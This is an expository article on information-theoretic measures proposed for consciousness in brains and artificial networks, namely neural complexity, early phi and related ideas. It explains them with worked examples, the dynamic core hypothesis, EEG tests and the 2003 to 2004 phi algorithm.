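# Neural complexity, causal density and early phi: measuring consciousness in artificial networks, 1994 to today

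## What the measures were meant to quantify

Neuroscientists devised neural complexity, phi (Φ) and causal density between 1994 and 2008 to measure how the parts of a network act separately and together. They hoped to capture at least part of what makes a brain conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. Researchers calculate the measures from a network's connections or from a record of its activity, using the same method for a patch of cortex, a computer simulation or the program that steers a robot.

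Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman introduced neural complexity in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994) to describe brain organisation. Local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates differ in anatomy and physiology, yet the brain works as a whole in perception and behaviour. The link to consciousness came later, and Tononi developed it furthest. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he asked about consciousness in newborn babies, animals, patients who lie awake but mute and almost motionless, and artifacts made of non-neural components. In all these cases, the subject's own report is missing or hard to interpret. Tononi concluded that it should be possible to build conscious artifacts.

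These measures appeal to people who build artificial networks because a number computed from a network's wiring or activity might show whether the network is conscious, how conscious it is, and which of its parts the consciousness belongs to. The question of which parts matter already arises for brains, since the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it barely affects experience. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, ask that such a measure also allow comparisons between systems and within a single one. In 2008, David Gamez used phi to predict which of 17,544 simulated neurons controlling a robot would be conscious.

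### Differentiation and integration

All three measures are based on two observations about experience, which Tononi introduces with a thought experiment. A person watches a blank screen that switches on and off, and says "light" or "dark". Beside the person, a photodiode, a simple light-sensitive device, beeps when the screen is lit. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything.

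Tononi locates the difference in the number of alternatives each state rules out, which is called differentiation. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one rules out only the other. The person could have seen any frame of any possible film, and each would have put the brain in a different state. Seeing the lit screen rules out all of them, whether or not the person thinks of them. The scene doesn't have to look complicated, because an experience of plain blue rules out all other possible experiences just as an experience of a busy street does.

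A large repertoire is not enough, however. An idealised one-megapixel camera has a sensor chip with a million photodiodes. If each is either on or off, the chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states and could enter a different one for every one of those film frames, yet Tononi assumes nobody would believe the camera is conscious. The photodiodes do not affect one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if its chip were cut into a million pieces, provided each piece still received its light. But cutting connections in the brain has drastic effects. Tononi argues that after surgeons divide the fibres between the two hemispheres, there are two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire than the original.

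The second observation, integration, is that each experience is a unified whole. A person cannot see the colours of a scene apart from its shapes, or the left half of the visual field independently of the right. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, use the same two observations to motivate a later version of phi. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, describe the pair as a common intuition about complex dynamics in general, that the parts of a system do different things while the system as a whole remains integrated. A brain organised like this might respond flexibly to many stimuli, which is a weaker claim than that it is conscious.

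The examples depend on the reader's own judgments about what is conscious. If the camera is not conscious, then a huge repertoire cannot be sufficient for consciousness. But the missing ingredient need not be interaction between the elements, because a sensor chip also lacks memory, goals, language and a body. Tononi partly answers this by pointing out that people dream vividly while signals between brain and body are much reduced, so a working connection to the body seems unnecessary at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the photodiode's status changed in the later form of the theory, where it counts as two interacting elements and is the simplest possible conscious thing, provided it is not part of a system with a higher phi. The camera's photodiodes taken together still have a phi of zero.

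### Entropy and shared information

Turning the two observations into numbers first requires choosing the network's elements and their possible states. In Tononi's simplified models, an element might stand for a group of neighbouring neurons, with states that last a few hundred milliseconds, roughly the time scale of conscious perception.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable's state. If state *i* has probability pᵢ, then

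H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. Entropy falls when some states are likelier than others, so a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits. A million independent photodiodes, each lit half the time, have a million bits. A tightly connected system that visited 2^1,000,000 states equally often would have a million bits as well, which is why Tononi could not use entropy alone.

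Mutual information is the entropy that two variables, or two groups of variables, share:

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

where H(AB) is the entropy of the two taken jointly. Suppose that units A and B are each on half the time, so that each has 1 bit of entropy, and that they match nine times in ten. Both are on 45% of the time and both off 45%, and each of the two possible mismatches takes up 5%. The joint entropy comes to 1.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. Anyone who observes A has removed about half of the uncertainty about B.

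| Behaviour of the two units | H(A) + H(B) | H(AB) | MI(A;B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Match 90% of the time | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always match | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Two on-off units, each on half the time, have four joint states and share no information if they are independent. If they are locked together, they share as much information as they can but have only two joint states. Shared information in such a pair rises by exactly as much as joint entropy falls, so the pair cannot have a lot of both. Larger networks can, and neural complexity, causal density and early phi are different attempts to define a quantity that is low when units are fully independent or fully locked together and high in between.

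For more than two elements there is a measure of total statistical dependence, which the literature calls integration:

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

Integration, I(X), is the sum of the elements' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole. For two elements, it equals their mutual information. For three on-off units that always match and are on half the time, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The name can mislead, because I(X) is highest when all the units do the same thing, and such a network has almost no differentiation. A high I(X) is therefore not the same as the unity of a rich experience.

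A group of units can also be dependent even when no pair of them is. Suppose A and B are independent, each on half the time, and C is on exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Any two of the three units are then independent, but any two determine the third, and I(X) is 1 bit. A method that measures only pairs misses this dependence.

Counting states becomes hopeless quite quickly. Twenty on-off units have 1,048,576 joint states, and a recording would have to visit each of them many times before anyone could estimate its probability. The usual shortcut is to assume that the activity is Gaussian, meaning that the elements jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. The entropy of *n* elements then depends only on their covariance matrix, which lists how much each element varies and how far each pair varies together:

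H(X) = ½ log₂((2πe)ⁿ |COV(X)|)

The vertical bars stand for the determinant, a single number computed from the matrix. It grows with the volume of the cloud that the network's states would form if someone plotted them as points, and correlation between elements flattens the cloud. Twenty elements require 210 variances and covariances in place of a million probabilities. (Many papers use the natural logarithm here, which gives the entropy in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

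The on-off units that matched nine times in ten had a correlation of 0.8. Two Gaussian units with that correlation and variances of 1 have a covariance matrix with a determinant of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Each unit has an entropy of 2.05 bits and the pair has a joint entropy of 3.36 bits, so they share about 0.74 bits. This is more than the on-off units share, so the kind of variable a researcher picks affects the result even when the correlation is the same.

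Barrett and Seth point out that the entropy of a continuous variable is strictly infinite, and that the formula gives a substitute called differential entropy. Its value depends on the units of measurement. Doubling every value of A raises both H(A) and H(AB) by 1 bit, but the mutual information between A and B stays the same because it depends on the difference between those entropies. The Gaussian assumption can also give wrong results. In the trio above, every covariance between A, B and C is zero, so the formula would give an integration of zero bits when the true figure is one.

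### Wiring, dependence and influence

None of these formulas shows why two units share information. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, distinguishes three kinds of connectivity: anatomical (physical links such as synapses and fibre pathways), functional (statistical dependence) and effective (causal interaction). Mutual information measures functional connectivity. Friston, Moran and Seth write in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* that finding functional connectivity does not commit one to any account of how the dependence arose.

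When the camera faces an ordinary scene, neighbouring photodiodes tend to brighten and darken together, because neighbouring parts of the scene tend to look alike. The photodiodes therefore have mutual information, and I(X) for the chip is well above zero, although no photodiode influences any other. Getting a score of zero for the camera requires either shutting out the common input or measuring causal influence. Tononi's analysis does both, treating the system as cut off from its surroundings, as a dreaming brain nearly is.

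Anatomical connections constrain effective connectivity but do not determine it, according to *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models*. For instance, a synapse has little effect on a neuron that is far from its firing threshold. Tononi describes simulations of part of the visual system in which the connections stay fixed while the network moves from a waking to a sleeping mode. The network responds in a specific way to each disturbance when awake, but in much the same way to all of them when asleep.

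### Capacity and process

Suppose unit A would switch on unit B if A came on, but both stay off throughout a recording. Their mutual information in the recording is zero because neither varies, yet stimulating A would reveal its influence on B. A measure of process describes what a network is doing, so it misses this influence, which a measure of capacity would count as part of what the network could do.

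Barrett and Seth trace the difference between measuring process and measuring capacity to the probabilities used in the formulas. A researcher interested in process weights each state by how often the network visits it. One interested in capacity assigns equal probability to every possible state, including states that may never occur. The 2004 version of phi measures capacity, whereas neural complexity and causal density measure process. Barrett and Seth lean towards process, citing the psychologist William James, who held that consciousness is a process.

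The choice leads to opposite conclusions about whether some imaginary brains are conscious. Tononi accepts that a brain in which no neuron was firing, but every neuron was ready to respond, would be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on". He also holds that a brain with blocked synapses, whose neurons were driven by electrodes to copy a normal brain's activity exactly, would be unconscious. A measure based only on recorded activity gives the silent brain a score of zero and the copy the same score as the original. Tononi defends his conclusion about the silent brain by comparison with mass, which can be described as the resistance a body *would* offer to acceleration but is real at every moment. Someone who thinks of experience as something a brain does will probably see the silent brain as a reason to reject the theory.

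Capacity is also much harder to measure. The experimenter has to disturb arbitrary groups of elements, repeatedly and reversibly, and Barrett and Seth judge this infeasible for any non-trivial system outside a simulation. In a simulation it is routine, because a program can set any unit to any state and then start again. This made artificial networks a natural place to try phi out, even for researchers with no interest in whether machines are conscious.

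### From a high score to a conscious network

A high score on one of these measures describes probabilities or causal influences in a network. Concluding that the network is conscious requires a further premise that connects the score with experience. That premise has to come from a theory of consciousness, since no calculation on the network can supply it.

What a score implies about consciousness depends on the premise connecting the two. If a high score is necessary for consciousness, a robot's controller with a low score is not conscious, but one with a high score may or may not be. If a high score is sufficient, a controller with a high score is conscious. Tononi's premise is stronger than either. He holds that subjective experience and the capacity to integrate information are the same thing, a fundamental quantity like mass or charge, regardless of what the system is made of. The score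 is itself an amount of consciousness only under a premise like this. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues call the theory divisive and its ambition unprecedented, since it offers one formula for every physical system.

Some of the people who worked on the other measures had much more modest aims. In *Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006), Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues compared all three measures and concluded that none captures the full complexity of the neural systems involved. They expected that some aspects of consciousness would be impossible to quantify. Co-author George Reeke gave the feeling of personhood and the feeling of past, present and future as examples in Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*.

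The evidence for a premise linking these measures to consciousness comes from brains. Tononi argues that the theory explains why the cerebellum contributes so little to experience and why consciousness fades in dreamless sleep. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) reviewed 182 studies in *Consciousness and complexity* and found that measures combining differentiation and integration reliably separate conscious from unconscious people. One exception is the 2008 version of phi, which failed to track loss of responsiveness under anaesthesia in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*. In studies of people, researchers can check the score against what subjects report, at the time or on waking, or against small but reliable signs in their behaviour. Researchers have no agreed check of this kind for simulated networks, and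 even if a measure sorted sleeping from waking people perfectly, machines that score high on it might not be conscious.

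## 1994 to 2001: neural complexity

Different areas of the cerebral cortex respond to different things, such as colour, movement or touch, but a person catching a ball uses many of them together. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted to measure how well a network combines such specialisation with joint action. A network can have both, although they seem to conflict, because small groups of its elements can be close to independent even when the elements of large groups depend strongly on one another. In *A measure for brain complexity*, they therefore looked at groups of different sizes.

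### Two forms of the measure

Suppose a network X has n elements and integration I(X), the total statistical dependence among them. If dependence built up in step with size, an average subset of k elements would have k/n of it. Neural complexity (C_N) adds up how far the subsets fall short of that share:

C_N(X) = Σ [(k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩], for k = 1 to n

Here Xₖ is a subset of k elements, and the angle brackets mean the average over all subsets of that size. A single element has no integration, so the first term is I(X)/n. The last term is zero because the only subset of size n is the network itself. C_N is high when a network has a lot of integration but little of it shows up in small subsets.

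The second form uses mutual information:

C_N(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

Each term is the average information that subsets of size k share with the rest of the network. This average is large only if the subsets have many states and those states make a difference to the rest of the network.

The two forms match because pairs of terms in the first add up to single terms in the second. Written in entropies, the first form is a sum of ⟨H(Xₖ)⟩ − (k/n)H(X) over subset sizes k. Adding the terms for sizes k and n − k gives ⟨H(Xₖ)⟩ + ⟨H(Xₙ₋ₖ)⟩ − H(X), since the two fractions sum to 1. This is the average mutual information between the subsets of size k and their complements. When n is even, the middle term, k = n/2, is not paired with another, so the forms agree only if the second counts half of that term. Some published formulas leave out the halving, so two programs can give different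 values of C_N for the same network.

*Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* calls the measure TSE complexity, after its inventors' initials, and uses "total correlation" for I(X).

### Four on-off units

Four units, each on half the time, are enough to show how C_N behaves. In the table below, a, b, c and d stand for independent fair coin flips, and units with the same letter always match. In the last system, three units are independent and the fourth is on exactly when an odd number of the other three are on.

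| System | I(X) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | C_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: a, b, c, d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies: a, a, a, a | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Two pairs: a, a, b, b | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Odd-number rule: a, b, c, rule | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Together, the two pairs have 2 bits of entropy instead of 4, so I(X) is 2 bits. At k = 2, the even share is 1 bit. Of the six subsets of two units, two are matched pairs with 1 bit of integration and four are mixed pairs with none, so the average is 0.33 and the term is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. At k = 3, the even share is 1.5 bits. Every subset of three units contains exactly one matched pair and so has 1 bit of integration, which makes the term 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

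The two pairs get the highest score even though they are independent of each other. Cutting the system between them would change nothing, as with the camera's sensor chip. The second form of C_N shows why the score is still high. Of the three ways to divide four units into two and two, the division between the pairs gives zero mutual information, but each of the other two separates both units from their copies and gives 2 bits. C_N averages over the divisions, so the zero lowers the score a little but doesn't rule the system out. Tononi's later measure, phi, uses the weakest division instead.

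Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *A probabilistic study of neural complexity*, generalize this result. They divide the sum by n + 1, which in the notation used here gives 2C_N/(n + 1), and prove that the rescaled score of a system with independent parts is the sum of the parts' scores. One matched pair scores 0.33, two unconnected pairs score 0.67, and four copies of one unit score 0.60. The 1994 paper did not compare systems of different sizes, so the rescaling was unnecessary there. Without it, adding unconnected parts raises the score even more. One pair has a C_N of 0.5, and adding a second, unconnected pair more than triples it. Ten unconnected pairs reach 35, while twenty copies of one unit reach only 9.5.

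*A measure for brain complexity* describes C_N as low when the components are completely dependent, but the four copies score 1.5, not far below 1.67. Buzzi and Zambotti prove that the score is zero only for independent units, which include units that never change, since a constant is independent of everything. A fully synchronised on-off network of n units has a C_N of (n − 1)/2. This is low only compared with what other networks of the same size can reach, and the gap is small when n is 4.

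The system with the odd-number rule has the same C_N as the four copies, although their structures are very different. The four copies share a single free bit, while the odd-number system has three. Any three of its units are independent, so the dependence appears only in the whole. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes C_N as highest when subsets are on average independent and the whole is far from it. The odd-number system has the independent subsets, but its rule creates only 1 bit of integration in total, and the two pairs have a higher C_N.

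The measure looks better in large networks. Buzzi and Zambotti show that the highest possible rescaled score grows in proportion to the number of units. If all the units are statistically interchangeable, however, the score per unit shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A large network with a top score must therefore have units that play different roles, which fits the idea of specialisation quite well. More surprisingly, they prove in the same paper that a sizeable fraction of the possible states never occurs in these top-scoring networks, so maximising C_N does not maximise the repertoire.

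### A cheaper version

Four units have seven bipartitions, and twenty have 524,287. The cost of computing C_N in full thus grows exponentially with the number of elements. In 1998 Tononi, Edelman and Sporns used a version that compares only single elements with everything else:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

The term H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about one element when all the others are known. Subtracting this term for every element from the total entropy leaves the part due to interactions among the elements. A network of twenty elements now needs twenty comparisons. *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures*, a later study of brain recordings, uses the name interaction complexity for this measure.

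This quantity equals n times the k = n − 1 term of the first form of C_N, so it reflects only the largest proper subsets. On the four systems in the table it gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 bits, with the odd-number rule highest and clearly above the four copies. This easier-to-compute version can therefore rank networks differently from C_N, and a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

### Cortical wiring in simulation

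The 1994 paper applied C_N to computer simulations of cortical areas that received no input, to find out how wiring affects the score. Scores were high in networks with four features of real cortex: dense connections, strong local connections that tie cells into groups, patchy connections between groups (a group's longer connections reach only some of the other groups), and many reciprocal connections, where two groups send signals to each other.

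These features fit the definition. With very few connections, the groups would be nearly independent, with little integration at any scale. If dense connections were spread evenly over the area, every group would receive much the same input and tend to do the same thing. Local clusters with selective links between them fall somewhere in the middle.

In 1996 Tononi, Sporns and Edelman extended the measure to networks that receive stimuli. They defined matching complexity as the change in C_N when signals arrive from the environment, and used it to assess how well the network's own correlations fit the statistical structure of its input. A simulated cortical area with random internal connections scored low, but it scored high after they adjusted the connections to amplify the correlations that the stimuli tended to strengthen. In the adjusted network, a small amount of information from the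 senses could trigger a much larger increase in the information that specialised groups shared. They interpreted this as a way for a brain to add context from its own wiring to what a stimulus contains.

Tononi and Sporns also searched for wiring that produces high C_N. In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, they started with random networks, rewired them slightly, and kept the variants with higher C_N. The networks became modular, dividing into clusters with dense internal connections. The long-range wiring of cat and macaque cortex is also modular, with regions that serve the same sense linked more often to one another than to regions that serve a different sense.

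The resemblance suggests, but doesn't establish, that brains evolved to have high C_N. Short connections also save space and energy, and they would produce clusters by themselves. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* makes a separate criticism, that a plain modular network can integrate information only by synchronising as a whole, which is inefficient.

### Why wiring affects the score

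A simulation can show that one wiring pattern has higher neural complexity (C_N) than another without explaining why. In *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, Barnett and Buckley (2009) derived a formula for C_N in terms of a network's connections. The formula holds when the connections are weak, and the computation it requires grows only polynomially with network size.

In *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010) first had to repair the model behind earlier calculations of neural complexity (C_N). In that model, which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman described in 1994, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the others' activity plus Gaussian noise. The equation had the same moment in time on both sides, and Barnett and colleagues report an error in the covariance matrix that Tononi and colleagues calculated from it. The error is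 easy to correct, but the corrected model updates in discrete steps and leads to conclusions that probably go against what Tononi and colleagues had in mind for C_N. Barnett and colleagues therefore switched to a continuous-time model with independent noise at each unit.

Write wᵢⱼ for the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. The largest part of their approximation then simplifies to

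C_N ≈ ((n + 1)/48) Σ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)²

with one term for each pair of units and the result in nats. Two one-way connections of strength w, placed between different pairs, add 2w² to the sum. If the same two connections run in opposite directions between one pair, they add (2w)² = 4w². Reciprocal wiring doubles their contribution, in line with the 1994 simulations. By the same formula, an excitatory connection and an equally strong inhibitory one running back add nothing, because the two strengths cancel.

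The next part of the approximation depends on triangles of connections. A triangle can form a loop, or it can connect one unit to another both directly and through a third. Both kinds contribute equally if their connections have the same strength. Three one-way connections of strength 0.1 contribute 5% more when they form a triangle than when they are scattered. Barnett and colleagues expect loops to contribute less the longer they are.

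They tested these ideas on a ring of units in which nearby units are more likely to be connected than distant ones. As connections spread farther around the ring, reciprocal connections become steadily rarer. Triangles are most common at an intermediate spread, and under some conditions C_N also peaks there. The 1994 paper had found a similar peak by directly specifying correlations that fade with distance, instead of deriving them from a network.

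Networks are also hard to compare using this formula, because a network can score higher just by having more or stronger connections. If all the connections are excitatory, each one adds to the sum. Doubling all the strengths quadruples the sum in any network. Barnett and Buckley recommend first rescaling the connections so that the networks have the same overall strength, measured by the largest absolute value of the connection matrix's eigenvalues. Some of the advantage of dense wiring found in 1994 may come just from having more connections. This analysis does not apply to strongly connected networks, where the approximation is no longer accurate.

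### The dynamic core

Before 1998, C_N described how a brain is organised, with no claim about experience. In *Consciousness and complexity*, Tononi and Edelman (1998) linked it to experience through their dynamic core hypothesis. They inferred that because experience is both integrated and differentiated, the neural process behind it must be too.

Sarasso and colleagues, whose review reuses the 1998 title, summarize the hypothesis as two principles. First, a group of neurons can contribute directly to experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster that achieves high integration within hundreds of milliseconds. A functional cluster is a set of elements that depend more strongly on one another than on anything outside the set. Second, the cluster must have a large repertoire of activity patterns, as indicated by high complexity. Tononi and Edelman thought that clusters form through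 reentrant interactions, in which signals pass rapidly back and forth between areas along reciprocal connections.

The cluster requirement solves the problem with two unconnected pairs. The units in each pair depend on each other but not on the other pair, so the four units form two clusters. C_N is then 0.5 for each pair, instead of 1.67 for a combined system that has no unity. A milder form of the problem remains when the pairs interact a little, because the definition requires dependence to be lower across the boundary than inside it but doesn't specify how much lower.

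The hypothesis needs both integration and variety. During a generalised seizure or deep sleep, large parts of the brain are active in step, so a measure of synchrony alone would show high integration even though the activity is stereotyped. The camera's sensor chip would score high on a measure of variety alone.

The hypothesis led to predictions about real brains. The wiring of the thalamus and cortex should generate much more complexity than that of the cerebellum or the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. Damage to the thalamus and cortex that impairs consciousness should lower complexity. So should dreamless sleep, general anaesthesia and generalised seizures, which leave the anatomy intact but change how neurons interact. Complexity should stay high in REM sleep, when people almost always dream.

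According to the principles as Sarasso and colleagues state them, high complexity is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The predictions are stronger than the principles, because they require complexity to fall whenever consciousness is lost.

### An early test on people

In *Application of a neural complexity measure to multichannel EEG* (2001), Van Putten and Stam tested Tononi and Edelman's prediction that people with reduced consciousness would have lower C_N. They used human electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode can serve as one element of the system. They computed C_N as a weighted sum of entropy differences across subsets of different sizes.

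Van Putten and Stam found instead that C_N rose in neurological disorders that severely reduce or abolish consciousness. They discussed several possible explanations and called for further work.

One possible explanation is that C_N behaves differently for continuous signals. The on-off units in the table can share at most 1 bit each, which limits how much synchrony can raise their score, but continuous signals such as voltages have no such limit. For four Gaussian channels in which every pair has the same correlation, C_N is 0.55 bits at a correlation of 0.5, 2.28 bits at 0.9 and 4.78 bits at 0.99. It keeps rising as the channels become more alike, without the expected fall at high synchrony. If slow waves spread over the whole scalp and made a patient's channels more similar, a Gaussian estimate of C_N could rise for that reason alone.

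Scalp electrodes also represent groups of neurons poorly. Each one picks up a mixture of activity from a wide area, and neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity. The channels would therefore be partly dependent even if the brain areas underneath did not interact. C_N cannot distinguish this dependence from dependence caused by interactions between areas, because it measures functional connectivity and not causal influence.

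These explanations could rescue the dynamic core hypothesis, but they would make C_N less useful in practice. If the Gaussian formula or the electrodes are at fault, brain complexity may still fall as consciousness fades, even though the computed C_N rises. A high C_N in a recording would then be an unreliable sign of consciousness, even in humans.

Later studies gave the general idea much more support. Sarasso and colleagues reviewed 182 studies, which consistently link loss of consciousness with lower complexity. The reviewers attribute the long wait for such evidence to the limits of recording techniques and computing power in the 1990s. The earliest study they reviewed dates from 2005, so the review does not cover the 2001 result. Most of the studies used measures other than C_N. In 102 of them, researchers extracted a network from the recordings and assessed its layout, and in 86 they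 assessed how varied the activity was over time. The findings therefore support the pairing of integration with differentiation much more than they support C_N.

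## 2003 to 2004: phi as the capacity to integrate information

Neural complexity depends on the activity that a network happens to produce, and researchers must decide beforehand which elements make up the network. Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, proposed a measure called Φ that avoids both limitations. They inject random noise into one part of a network and measure how the other part responds, so only causal influence counts. They judge a set of elements by its weakest division, whereas C_N averages over all divisions. They repeat the calculation on every subset to find where an integrated system begins and ends. Tononi explains that the bar in the letter Φ stands for information and the circle for the single entity that integrates it.

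### Effective information

Suppose a researcher divides a set of elements into two parts, A and B, and wants to know how much A can influence B. The researcher replaces A's outputs with independent noise sources that have the maximum possible entropy, so every combination of outputs from A turns up equally often. Effective information is the mutual information between that noise and B:

EI(A→B) = MI(A^Hmax; B)

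B cannot affect the noise, so anything the two parts share must come from A's influence on B. Swapping the roles gives EI(B→A), which is usually a different number, and the total for the division is

EI(A↔B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Two units that both copy a third unit always match, and a recording of them shows 1 bit of mutual information. But noise in one has no effect on the other, so their effective information is zero. The noise can also reveal the influence of a unit that stays off throughout a recording.

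EI(A→B) is high when different outputs from A cause different responses in B. A strong connection doesn't guarantee a high value. If every output from A made all of B fire, B would have only one response and EI(A→B) would be zero. The value cannot exceed the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is smaller. The rest of the network stays in place during the procedure, so noise from A can also reach B indirectly, as Tononi and Sporns point out, through elements that belong to neither part.

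### The algorithm

The full calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a subset S of at least two elements.
2. Divide S into two parts, A and B.
3. Replace A's outputs with noise and measure EI(A→B). Do the same with B to get EI(B→A), and add the two.
4. Divide the sum by the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is smaller.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every bipartition of S. The one with the lowest result in step 4 is the minimum information bipartition, the weakest link of S.
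6. Take the sum from step 3 for that bipartition, without the division in step 4. This is Φ(S).
7. Repeat for every subset and rank the subsets by Φ. Discard those with a Φ of zero and those that lie inside a larger subset with a higher Φ.

The subsets that remain are the complexes, and the one with the highest Φ is the main complex.

Step 4 stops the search from always settling on a lopsided division. *Measuring Integrated Information*, a later comparison of such measures, explains that the smaller part limits how much information can pass between the two. A single on-off unit can send at most 1 bit and receive at most 1 bit, so the value for separating it from the rest is never more than 2 bits. Without step 4, no network of on-off units could have a Φ above 2 bits, however large or well connected it was. Tononi notes that with step 4, other things being equal, the weakest link usually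 divides the system into halves.

### Small networks

If two on-off units, A and B, each copy the other's last state at every step, noise in A at one step gives B 1 bit of entropy at the next, all of it due to A. Noise in B does the same to A. The pair has only one bipartition, so Φ is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

If two such pairs have no connections between them, the effective information across the division between the pairs is zero. The four units together therefore have a Φ of zero, and each pair is a separate complex with a Φ of 2 bits. Two unconnected pairs had a higher C_N than four copies of one unit. Tononi used a similar arrangement to explain complexes in 2004 and again in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* (2005).

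If B copies A but nothing runs back from B to A, then EI(A→B) is 1 bit, EI(B→A) is zero, and Φ is 1 bit. A network can have a positive Φ even if it is feedforward, meaning that signals never return to a unit they have already passed through. Two of Tononi's examples are feedforward. In one, four elements form a chain, 1→2→3→4. In the other, element 1 connects to each of the other three. Each network is a single complex, and Tononi gives both a Φ of 10 bits.

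Adding the two directions makes this possible, because influence in one direction can make up for a complete lack of it in the other. Balduzzi and Tononi found that feedforward networks could still reach high values on the 2008 measure, though inefficiently. The 2014 version of the theory rules them out. *System Integrated Information* (2023) also excludes them by requiring every part of a system to affect the rest and be affected by it.

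A ring of four units, in which each unit copies the one before it, shows what the normalisation does:

| Division | EI in both directions | Smaller maximum entropy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit and the other three (four such divisions) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 |
| Two neighbours and the other two (two such divisions) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Units 1 and 3, and units 2 and 4 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 |

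The weakest link separates two neighbours from the other two, and Φ is 2 bits. Every smaller subset has a Φ of 0 or 1 bit, so the whole ring is the only complex. A ring of a hundred units would also have a Φ of 2 bits, because cutting a ring into two arcs breaks only two connections. Adding units does not by itself raise Φ, whereas C_N grew with every unconnected pair added.

### The number of divisions

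The whole ring has seven bipartitions, but the algorithm has to examine 25, because it also divides the four subsets of three units and the six pairs. For a network of n units, each unit can go into A, go into B or stay out, which allows 3ⁿ arrangements. A is empty in 2ⁿ of these and B is empty in 2ⁿ, with the arrangement that leaves every unit out counting in both groups. This leaves 3ⁿ − 2·2ⁿ + 1 arrangements. Swapping A and B gives the same bipartition, so the number to examine is half of that:

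(3ⁿ + 1)/2 − 2ⁿ

The formula gives 3,025 bipartitions for eight units and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ for 24, and each extra unit roughly triples the number. A computer that handled a million bipartitions per second would need about 39 hours for 24 units and about 11 billion years for 50. Gamez's network of 17,544 neurons was far too large to search exhaustively, so he had to approximate.

Most of this computation goes into finding the boundaries of the complexes. Eight units taken as a fixed whole have only 127 bipartitions, but searching every subset raises the total to 3,025.

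### Eight-unit networks

Tononi and Sporns worked mostly with simulated networks of eight units, small enough to search completely. They used the same kind of linear model with Gaussian noise as in the work on C_N, and the strengths of a unit's incoming connections usually added up to 0.5. Because the system was linear, they could calculate the covariance matrix, and from it the entropies, directly from the wiring without running a simulation. To turn A into a noise source, they set all connections within A and into A to zero. They then set the noise coefficient to 1 for A's units and 0.00001 for all other units, so that the results would depend on the wiring and hardly at all on the background noise.

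In one example network, Tononi and Sporns searched every subset and bipartition and ranked the complexes by Φ. A whole network can count as a complex even if parts of it have higher Φ, because a subset is discarded only if a larger subset containing it has a higher value. Complexes can therefore be nested, and one unit can belong to several.

Tononi reports that a search for the wiring with the highest Φ produced an eight-unit network with a Φ of 74 bits. Every unit had a different pattern of connections, but signals from any unit could reach any other. Spreading the same amount of connection evenly over all pairs of units lowered Φ to 20 bits. Arranging it into four independent modules produced four complexes of 20 bits each.

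The evenly connected network is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so explains these numbers. Each unit receives connections of strength 0.5/7, or about 0.071, from the other seven. If four units become noise sources, each of the remaining four receives the same sum of the four noises, so only one signal crosses the division in each direction. The effective information one way is

EI = ½ ln(1 + 4 × 4 × 0.071² / 0.00001²) ≈ 10.3

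and the total for both directions is 20.5. With varied wiring, each receiving unit gets a different mixture of the noises, so up to four separate signals can cross each way. The optimised network's 74 is close to four times the value for the uniform one. What Tononi calls functional specialisation is, in these models, largely a matter of how many different signals can cross the weakest division.

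The calculation also shows that the published "bits" are probably nats. Tononi's description of the method uses natural logarithms, and base-2 logarithms would give 29.6 for the uniform network instead of 20.5. Multiplying the published values by 1.44 should convert them to bits. The difference in units doesn't affect comparisons between the networks, and the values below are as published.

The amount of background noise matters much more, so a Φ value means little without the noise level. With a noise coefficient of 0.1, the uniform network's Φ falls from 20.5 to 2.2, although its wiring is the same. When noise is low, the strength of a connection has little effect. A single one-way connection of strength 0.5 contributes 10.8, and one of strength 0.0417, which Tononi and Sporns used between the modules of a strongly modular network, still contributes 8.3.

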